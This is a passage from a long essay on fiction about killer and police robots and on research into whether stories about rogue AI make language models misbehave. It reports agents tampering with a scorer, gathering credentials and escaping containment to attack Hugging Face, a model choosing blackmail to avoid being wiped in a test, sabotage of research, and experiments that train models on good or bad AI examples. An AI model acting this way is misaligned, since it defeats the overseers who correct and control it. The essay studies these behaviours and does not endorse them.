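In a revolt, the agents would need an aim of their own. They treated the scorer and the records of their work as obstacles and tried to tamper with both, but passing the test was an aim OpenAI had given them. The best evidence for a new aim is that some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and passwords for what they called the "swarm" or the "collective". They may have learned those words from science fiction, but the words alone don't show that the agents wanted to be free of anyone. In *Brief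 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

None of the four accounts fits completely, but Hamilton's imaginary drone may be the closest match. Like the agents, it attacked whatever kept it from earning points. His claim that such an outcome was plausible looks stronger now than it did in 2023. However, the agents attacked a scoring program and other people's computers, and there is still no real case of a drone killing its operator.

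### Toby Walsh's objection

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, thinks the films have misled people about the danger. In a 2022 article for The Conversation, he wrote that real killer robots "won't be sentient humanoid robots with evil intent". He thinks such machines are many decades away, if not centuries, and that robots may never be sentient. He worries about much simpler machines, such as the armed drones in Ukraine, which are only a little more sophisticated than those in a hobby shop. Their software, he says, increasingly finds, tracks and destroys targets. He considers films about ordinary armed drones, such as *Eye in the Sky* (2015), the most accurate.

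The Dallas case supports his view, since the robot there was a bomb-disposal machine and the intent was entirely human. He was also sceptical of manufacturers' promises. He called a recent pledge by six robotics companies not to arm their robots mostly virtue signalling, because other people had already mounted guns on copies of one company's robot dog. Bry's change of mind at Skydio suggests that this scepticism was justified.

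Walsh's objection applies to *The Terminator* and perhaps to *R.U.R.*, but to fewer stories than he implies. ED-209 and the watchbirds aren't sentient and have no evil intent, and much of the fiction about police robots already reflects his point that a machine can be deadly without intending harm.

The July incident is harder to reconcile with his view. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last one. That judgement is about AI, but someone who shares it could reasonably say that part of the fiction has come true. Hundreds of AI agents cooperated for days in an attack that no human had ordered, and got round the controls meant to contain them. Machines that do this in films usually have minds and grudges, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test and nobody has shown that they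 feel anything.

Walsh contrasts evil sentient robots, which are far off, with simple ones, which are already here, but the agents were neither. He could correctly answer that the agents had no bodies or weapons, and that the robots now killing people in wars are still the simple ones he described. But his remedy would not cover the agents. He wants countries to regulate autonomous weapons as they regulate chemical ones, so that arms companies can't openly sell them, whereas OpenAI was testing a research model that it had no plans to release.

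## Whether the stories mislead the public or warn it

The protesters who told San Francisco's supervisors "We all saw that movie" were using a film to argue about a real policy. Toby Walsh would probably say the film had misled them. But it could also have taught them to ask who gives the order to kill, which was the question the supervisors were voting on.

### How common the rogue machine is

Both views assume that machines in fiction usually go wrong. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, draws 9,056 questions from moments in 824 works when a robot or an AI has to decide something. Each question describes the situation and lists several possible actions, including the one taken in the story. Human judges marked the actions they would accept for some of the questions, and the machines in the stories had chosen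 an acceptable action only 21.2 per cent of the time.

In the question about *The Terminator*, for example, Skynet is about to launch nuclear missiles at cities. The judges rejected the launch and accepted gentler alternatives, such as having Skynet tell humanity its concerns. By contrast, WALL-E, the rubbish-compacting robot of the 2008 film, acts as the judges wanted by looking after a living plant he finds.

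The figure doesn't mean that four in five fictional machines go rogue. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, so stories in which robots just do their work were unlikely to be included. They then drew eleven questions, on average, from each work, all about important decisions. A robot that behaves well for most of a film but badly at the climax would have a poor record.

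The researchers did not give the language model the books or films, so it had to reproduce the plots from its training. In their question about Skynet, it attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it regards people as a threat. They acknowledge this mistake and argue, reasonably, that it hardly matters if the aim is to produce hard choices. But it matters a good deal to anyone studying the fiction, because it turns a machine defending itself into one that takes its purpose too literally.

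Ninety-five of the works are scientific books, and one question comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy that uses a paperclip-making AI as a thought experiment. People judged the answers to only 51 questions, and the 21.2 per cent appears to rest on those. If so, each question accounts for about two percentage points. Even if the 51 were a random sample of the whole set, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 35 per cent.

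People can also reject the decisions of a machine that has not gone rogue. The robot police of *THX 1138* would score badly, even though they do what their rulers want.

So the number shows only that machines in memorable dilemmas tend to do what people would not want. Writers have good reasons to portray machines this way. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), storytelling favours conflict, and studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes. A film about a police robot that never hurts anybody would be hard to sell.

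Sermanet and his colleagues also had the language model turn the stories into rules for robots. One rule, based on *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". They treat this rule as a sign of the fiction's bias towards conflict. Asimov's Third Law would not allow a robot to use violence against humans to defend itself, though human police officers claim that right.

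In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, again including non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, the hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. The pair that concerns police robots is dominance and uprising. People hope that intelligent machines will give them power over their enemies, and fear that the machines will use that power against them. OCP wants ED-209 because it is heavily armed and never tires, and the same qualities make it dangerous to OCP's staff.

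The pairing explains why the rogue machine recurs, but not how often. Cave and Dihal think control determines whether people feel the hope or the fear. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the Royal Society's workshops, likewise found that control and its loss are recurring themes in films about AI.

### Skynet and King Arthur

Erik Sofge wrote Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* in 2014, soon after Stephen Hawking warned in a newspaper that AI might end humanity. Sofge points out that Hawking was responding to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who becomes a dangerous AI. Hawking had no alarming new result from robotics to report. Sofge thinks people have repeated the plot of *R.U.R.* for nearly a century without noticing that its robots stand for the working class.

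Sofge objects when somebody brings Skynet into a discussion of drones, though he doesn't want Hollywood to stop making films about rogue machines. He compares the Skynet references to an article on British security that mentions King Arthur waking up to save the country. Drones can kill people, and he thinks talk of Skynet makes it harder to see how.

The Royal Society's report is more specific about the damage. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. They worried that humanoid robots would distract from existing problems, such as biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into gripping stories. False fears could also lead governments to regulate the wrong things, or put people off useful technology. The workshops gathered informed opinion and did not measure any of these effects.

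An article in ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, concludes that "killer robots are the least of our problems" and gives examples of the neglected ones. Trading algorithms set off a stock-market crash in 2010 that wiped out a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. From 2017 the Australian government's "robo-debt" programme pursued tens of thousands of people for money they did not owe, because officials trusted automated data-matching.

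In policing, the neglected machine may be software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It has no body or gun, but it can send officers to the wrong address. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports a survey for the Royal Society in which Britons feared AI in household devices and driverless cars more than predictive policing, as critics of the films would expect. However, people could worry about being run over by a driverless car without ever having seen a film.

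Stories can also mislead people by reassuring them. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics. She finds this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device.

Parts of Sofge's essay have aged badly. He quotes the novelist and roboticist Daniel H. Wilson, who called a walking, talking AI "very fanciful" and said it would be overkill for any real problem. Ordinary people now talk to AI systems every day. Sofge also thought it was a mistake to imagine separate AIs joining forces, because they don't naturally work well together. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Skynet is still a fantasy, but a danger can be real even if it first appeared in a film.

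### Thinking about control in advance

Defenders say the stories let people think about how to control a machine before anyone has built it, while the design is still easy to change. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) adds that once a story has spelled out a frightening possibility, people can examine it and dismiss it if it makes no sense. A story can also make a fear credible that had seemed too far-fetched to consider. The article concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI.

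In 1953, readers of "Watchbird" who had never come across a machine that learned could see that the definition of murder was incomplete and that weekly repairs were a poor way to keep control, without having to believe that anyone would build a watchbird. Similarly, *RoboCop* suggests that a city council could ask any supplier of police equipment whether it has left instructions in the equipment that the police can't see.

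"Watchbird" and "Brillo" weaken the complaint that killer robots distract people from robo-debt, because both stories come close to describing a system that applies a rule mechanically and harms people the rule's writers had not considered. Even ANU Reporter recommends "Metalhead" as a plausible picture of an autonomous weapon.

Far more people, however, have seen *The Terminator* than have read "Watchbird". Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, defends the popular films as well, and observes that calls to restrict autonomous weapons bring on "the usual rush" of references to *The Terminator* and *RoboCop*. *RoboCop* is easier to defend because it shows who bought the robot and who armed it. Skynet's handlers hardly appear in the first *Terminator* film, so viewers can learn much less from it about what the handlers should have done differently.

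Fear can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that frightening ideas about nuclear power had helped its developers take safety seriously from early on. But nuclear power was developed after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a serious accident at Windscale soon followed, so the fear did not depend on fiction.

Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate on these weapons. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), he wonders whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had not made the films.

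### Opinion on autonomous weapons

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, has spent years studying a question close to Scharre's. In a 2013 survey she oversaw, 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Critics suspected that the phrase "killer robots" had caused the opposition, but Carpenter found that using it made people no more likely to support a campaign for a ban. She concluded that people find the weapons frightening whatever they are called.

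Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, thought opinion depended more on the circumstances. He gave people scenarios in which autonomous weapons were more necessary, and support rose. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. If she had described weapons that "turned on their masters", she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that they agreed on the main result, that attitudes vary with the context people are given.

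Carpenter is right that such a scenario would be an unfair way to measure existing public opinion. But because it is the plot of a rogue-machine story, it would be suitable for testing how such a story affects opinion.

Kevin Young and Carpenter came closer to testing the stories' effect on opinion in 2018. They describe their experiment in an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If thinking about the films makes people more hostile to the weapons, the first group should have been more hostile.

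Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. The phrase "killer robots" again made no difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others were, and the difference was larger if they had answered the film questions first.

Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because nobody in it watched a film. Half the sample only recalled films before giving an opinion. If a lifetime of such films had already shaped people's opinions, a reminder would add little, so one would expect this result whether the films had a large effect years ago or none at all.

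The difference between heavy viewers and other people is a correlation. The films may have turned viewers against the weapons, or people who distrust the weapons may enjoy the films. Who got the film questions first was random, so the stronger reaction among heavy viewers is better evidence of an effect. But that effect is of remembering films, and the evidence comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more likely.

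Fans may also think more about new technology in general. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, by Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, reports a national survey in which people who paid more attention to science fiction were more likely to see both risks and benefits in human genome editing. If the same holds for robots, a fan who worries about armed robots may also be unusually keen on robots that inspect bombs.

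### Fears about AI in general

In 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, reported a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. They turned the four pairs of hopes and fears into short statements and asked about each. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers might do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
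| Obsolescence: AI might replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons might strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The statement about an uprising mentions neither robots nor an attack, so the 30 per cent of Britons who agreed with it did not necessarily expect a robot revolt. Somebody could agree with it while thinking about banks. The answers on dominance, which involves weapons that stay under control, are more surprising. The researchers had meant it as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned as excited.

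When the survey's researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only fourteen mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. The work named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title. People don't always know where their ideas come from, so their answers don't rule out an influence from films. Cave and his colleagues leave the question to further research.

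The metaphors Americans use for AI don't suggest that decades of stories about rogue machines have made them see it as an enemy. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected metaphors from about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Some called AI a thief, but most of the metaphors made it sound warm and competent, and they became warmer over the period. The participants were presumably thinking of chatbots, though, and someone who likes chatbots can still object to armed police robots.

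More recent fears of AI have causes other than films. Euronews (2026) reports a British survey in which four in ten people said that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, and almost half would rather avoid it. The same article describes a boycott of ChatGPT that grew rapidly after OpenAI made a deal with the American military in February. The influence of films is now harder to separate from the influence of the news than it was in 2018.

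### Before and after a text or a film

An anonymous AI researcher working near Hollywood joked in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) that his colleagues were dismayed by what robot films might do to impressionable young minds. He then admitted that he had no idea what effect the films had, and that for all he knew, millions of children were watching *The Matrix* and deciding to study AI.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether reading about AI changes people's views of it. In one part of the experiment, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

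The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was above 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. The safety-testing questions differed before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused part of that change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether opinions changed about the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to the fiction.

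The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI systems. Half the texts used human terms, such as "think", and half avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Carpenter's results on the phrase "killer robots" fit the same pattern, in which people respond more to what a machine does than to what it is called.

All the texts were non-fiction, so readers presumably took them as claims about the real world. The researchers also asked for opinions only once after the reading. Their experiment shows that a text can change some views in under an hour, but the change could have worn off within days.

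In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. The other film was about time travel and had no robots. Students who saw *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot carer could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large about two weeks later. Overall, they were no more willing than the other group to use such a robot.

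The researchers do find an indirect link between the film and greater willingness to use a robot. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that it suited their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the experiment assigned only the films at random, so the last two links are correlations. The researchers also accept that a film about the dangers of technology might have had a more negative effect.

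This is the best evidence here of a lasting change, and it concerns how people picture robots more than how they feel about them. *RoboCop* could have a similar effect. Viewers may become no more afraid of robots but still come away with a vivid idea of a police robot that picks its own targets, although an officer steers most of the real ones.

### Testing it with a police robot

None of these experimenters showed participants a police robot. A good test would begin with a short film about a police robot on patrol with an officer, shot with five endings. In the first, the robot obeys and nobody gets hurt. In the other four, it kills the officer, each time for a different one of the four reasons given in the stories. The researchers would randomly assign viewers to the endings, and another group would watch a thriller without robots.

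The researchers would have to test whether viewers fear the right machines, not just whether they are afraid, since both sides expect a killing to frighten people. They could describe three real or proposed machines to viewers: a remote-controlled robot that inspects bombs, an armed robot that needs an officer's approval for every shot, and an armed robot that needs no approval. If the film misleads viewers, they should turn against all three, and might wrongly believe that the robot in Dallas chose its own target. Viewers who have been warned should object mainly to the third robot and ask who can stop it or change its orders.

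The study would also need many participants. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires roughly 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Detecting a modest effect of 0.2 therefore takes 400 people per group, or 2,400 for all six. With 28 students per group, Appel and his colleagues could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.75, which is large for a single film. The new study should repeat the questions after six months, so it would need extra people at the start to allow for dropouts.

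One short film can't reproduce the effect of thirty years of watching *The Terminator*. Researchers could study long-term exposure by following a group of teenagers into adulthood and recording what they watch, but the teenagers would choose their own films, so the results would again be correlational.

A story can also affect policy without changing average opinion. A film may matter most through its effect on the few people who organise a protest, so Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its events. Someone could still ask the people who carried the signs in San Francisco which movie they meant and whether they would have come without it.

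## Whether the stories teach language models to misbehave

Researchers can decide what a language model reads, so they can run something close to the long experiment that is impractical with cinema audiences because nobody can control which robot films people watch over thirty years. Several teams have tried this to find out whether stories about treacherous machines help to make real machines treacherous.

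The suspicion comes from the way developers build these models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes *R.U.R.*, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and many arguments about both. To predict a story well, the model has to learn how different kinds of characters tend to behave, and the SciFi-Benchmark questions suggest that AI characters tend to behave badly when it matters. In post-training, the next stage, developers teach the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. But they can't train it for every situation, and in an unfamiliar one it may fall back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining and act like the AIs in those stories.

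Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what an AI system's developers or users intend, and on this theory people help to cause it by describing it. The model would need no grudge to turn on its handlers, because it would have learned the behaviour from human writing, just as it learned to write sonnets. Martha Wells had already joked about this in *Artificial Condition*, where a robot talks the way people imagine robots talk.

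### Four models with different reading

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. The models have 6.9 billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after they had filtered out documents about AI or about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the text. The researchers trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

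The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short dilemmas, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. About two thirds of the dilemmas involved situations that the invented documents also covered. The rest came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carries over to new situations.

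The table gives the misalignment rate, the share of questions on which a model picked the misaligned option. The last row is an extra model whose training included the bad examples only in about the final tenth. The last column gives the rate after post-training, with the models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
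|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text and bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text and good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Ordinary text, with bad examples near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |

The best evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm is that the filtered model did better than the ordinary model on both sets of questions. The added bad examples are weaker evidence. The model trained on them chose the misaligned option 51 per cent of the time, which doesn't show a preference for misaligned answers because random answering would give about the same result. On the held-out questions, the bad examples made no difference. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

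Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read bad examples from the beginning misbehaved less than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. But the model that read the bad examples late still behaved worse than the ordinary one, and nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters so much. Training is expensive, so the researchers could not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.

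The experiment also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from fiction. The filter removed news reports and safety research as well as stories about AIs like Skynet, and the invented documents included mock research papers, lectures and news articles as well as science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers tried giving good examples in fiction alone, and the results were poor. One set of stories put a cheerful, steadfast AI companion into old books such as *Huckleberry Finn*. It improved the model's behaviour much less than short, direct accounts of what an AI did in a crisis. Much of a story describes scenery and other people, and a small model may learn little from a pleasant companion on a raft about whether to deceive its developers. Stories about machines behaving badly may not be equally weak, since the machine's bad behaviour is central to the plot in *The Terminator*.

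### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial systems, and described the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three heavily in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training that might have hidden the effect.

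On the multiple-choice dilemmas, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, that order mostly did not hold. On a test of whether a model would blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced, the copy trained on text about good AIs did best, but the copy trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the copy trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores were about the same.

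This fits poorly with the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, because a model just trained on hundreds of thousands of accounts of AI wrongdoing should have been the most dangerous of the three. After seeing the results, OpenAI guessed that any document about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in it behaves. If that guess is right, a cautionary tale may affect a language model roughly as its author meant it to affect people.

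### Claude and the blackmail test

The most widely reported evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it published a test in which a model reads a fictional organisation's email. In one version, the model learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. Models from other companies also chose blackmail.

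The test is itself a piece of fiction, and Anthropic wanted it to be dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team who said the point was to have something to tell policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

*Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), considers two explanations for this behaviour. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or might have left gaps. The researchers favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the test gives the model tools and lets it act. They think that without relevant training, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI to do in one. It "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

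The first piece of evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It did so considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, although the rate was quite high even then. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude. It is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because a model that stops playing Claude could be playing a film robot, a crooked scientist or no particular character.

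The second piece of evidence is that training on some stories can reduce misbehaviour. The researchers had a model write stories about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing worse than a difficult conversation. Some narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or kept calm. Training on these stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so the stories contributed to the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the calm inner life matters or whether stories about any AI that is kind and ethical would have the same effect.

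These stories succeeded where the *Huckleberry Finn* ones had mostly failed. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories explain why the AI acts as it does, but nobody has tested which difference explains the better results.

Other training methods reduced misbehaviour without using stories. When the researchers trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, but it fell to 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial reduction from training on documents that discuss a model's specification, the written rules for its behaviour.

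Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on very similar scenarios, so their scores mean less than those of later models.

### From a cure to a cause

Even if good stories improve Claude, that doesn't mean bad stories had harmed it. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection at length. "Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it into existence. The essay accepts that pretraining shapes behaviour, and doubts only the narrower claim that text about evil AIs caused the blackmail.

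The essay's author offers two other explanations in the discussion below it. Claude may have been imitating human blackmailers, casting itself as the disgruntled employee. Or post-training may have given it a weak drive to gain power, and it used its general knowledge to work out that blackmail would help. Enough good stories could overwhelm either tendency.

If models learn blackmail from fiction, stories about human blackmailers are a strong candidate for the source. Police robots in fiction shoot people, electrocute them or inject them with morphine, but from ED-209 to Murderbot they hardly ever threaten to reveal an affair. That plot usually comes from stories about people. The test also includes a secret, a deadline and a man with something to lose, so any reader of thrillers would guess what comes next. *The Storyteller in the Model (2026)* makes a broader argument of this kind, reviewing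 evidence that models absorb general storytelling patterns, such as the underdog, the antagonist and rising tension, and that these patterns affect their answers more as a conversation goes on. If that is right, removing every robot story from the training data would leave most of the problem in place.

One of the replies to the essay defends Anthropic reasonably well. The good stories at least show that a model's early training text can still affect its behaviour after ordinary post-training, as the theory requires. The best remedy for a problem also doesn't have to resemble its cause, so the success of the advice conversations isn't evidence against science fiction as the source.

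Two other papers explain such behaviour without assuming that models learned it from stories. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation (2026)* treats it as a possible side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, since a system that has been wiped can't finish its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to get a passing score, which fits this explanation better than it fits imitation of a film. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops? (2026)* takes its explanation from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which HAL tried to kill his crew because his orders contradicted each other, and with the crew dead he would no longer have to lie to them. The paper argues that developers put language models in a similar position by rewarding them both for serving users and for suspecting them. A model might then behave like HAL because of these conflicting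 demands, even if it had never read about him.

More recent failures are also hard to trace to the stories. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Although sabotage would suit a rogue machine in a film, coaching whistleblowers doesn't resemble anything Skynet does.

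*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) measured how firmly reading of this kind shapes a model's behaviour. One model, whose task was to send out trading ships, read many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then practised on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers trained another copy the same way but changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, to favour profit. That copy followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

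Reading therefore seems to matter most where later training doesn't settle how the model should behave, which is what Anthropic thinks happened with Claude 4. But if 164 examples can undo the effect of a large body of text about the charter, they might also undo the effect of a large body of text about Skynet, and good stories would protect just as weakly against later training that rewards the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

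To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train one model with the news and the safety research but without stories about rogue machines, and another with the stories but without the news or the research. A third model should be trained without stories in which people blackmail each other. If the third model did not threaten Kyle, that would be good evidence that the robot stories were not responsible.

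### What the headlines did with "most likely"

Anthropic described the cause in three ways. The technical post says the model most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction. The company's shorter public article attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model without saying that science fiction caused it. A post on X, the most widely shared of the three, says the company believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text could include a newspaper column or a safety researcher's warning.

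News coverage left out much of the doubt. Leistner's Euronews headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), presents a belief as a finding. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), is almost as firm, but the article quotes "most likely" near the top. The Next Web (2026) writes that "Claude did what the stories said it would do", although its list of stories includes Reddit threads and earnest think-pieces. IFLScience describes the change of name as part of the blackmail test, but the published result comes from the test about cancer research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* is more careful, saying only that the responses "may have originated" in such text.

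Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming the internet at large. That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, much as "only a glitch" was for Dick Jones. The accusation is fairer to the post on X than to the technical post, which mainly faults Anthropic's own safety training for leaving a gap.

### Whether writers should change anything

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that even if the theory were true, the company that chose to train a model on such stories would be responsible. Čapek could not have known that a machine would read *R.U.R.* Many living authors never agreed to have their work used this way, and they have little obligation to write better-behaved robots for the company's benefit. According to IFLScience, Anthropic agreed last year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who said it had used their work without permission.

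The evidence gives writers little reason to stop writing about bad machines. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing all text about AI. After post-training, even the model that had read extra examples of bad behaviour from the start did better than the filtered one (21 per cent against 28, where lower is better). The LessWrong essay weakly favours leaving out psychotic machines like Skynet but keeping serious arguments about why an AI might seek power. A capable model could work those out anyway, for instance from the Spanish conquest of America. Developers who want stories about admirable AIs can have a model write them, as Anthropic did with 12,000 stories.

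A writer who still wants to help doesn't have to make the robot harmless. The good examples that worked best often show an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Murderbot makes this kind of choice when it watches television instead of committing mass murder. A tempted robot also makes a better story than a contented one, so the writer and the safety researcher want roughly the same thing here.

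They might disagree about which robots are good. In the dilemma about the successor, the aligned answer follows the developers' official specification. RoboCop's official specification includes the fourth directive, so by that standard he sets a good example when he freezes in front of Dick Jones.
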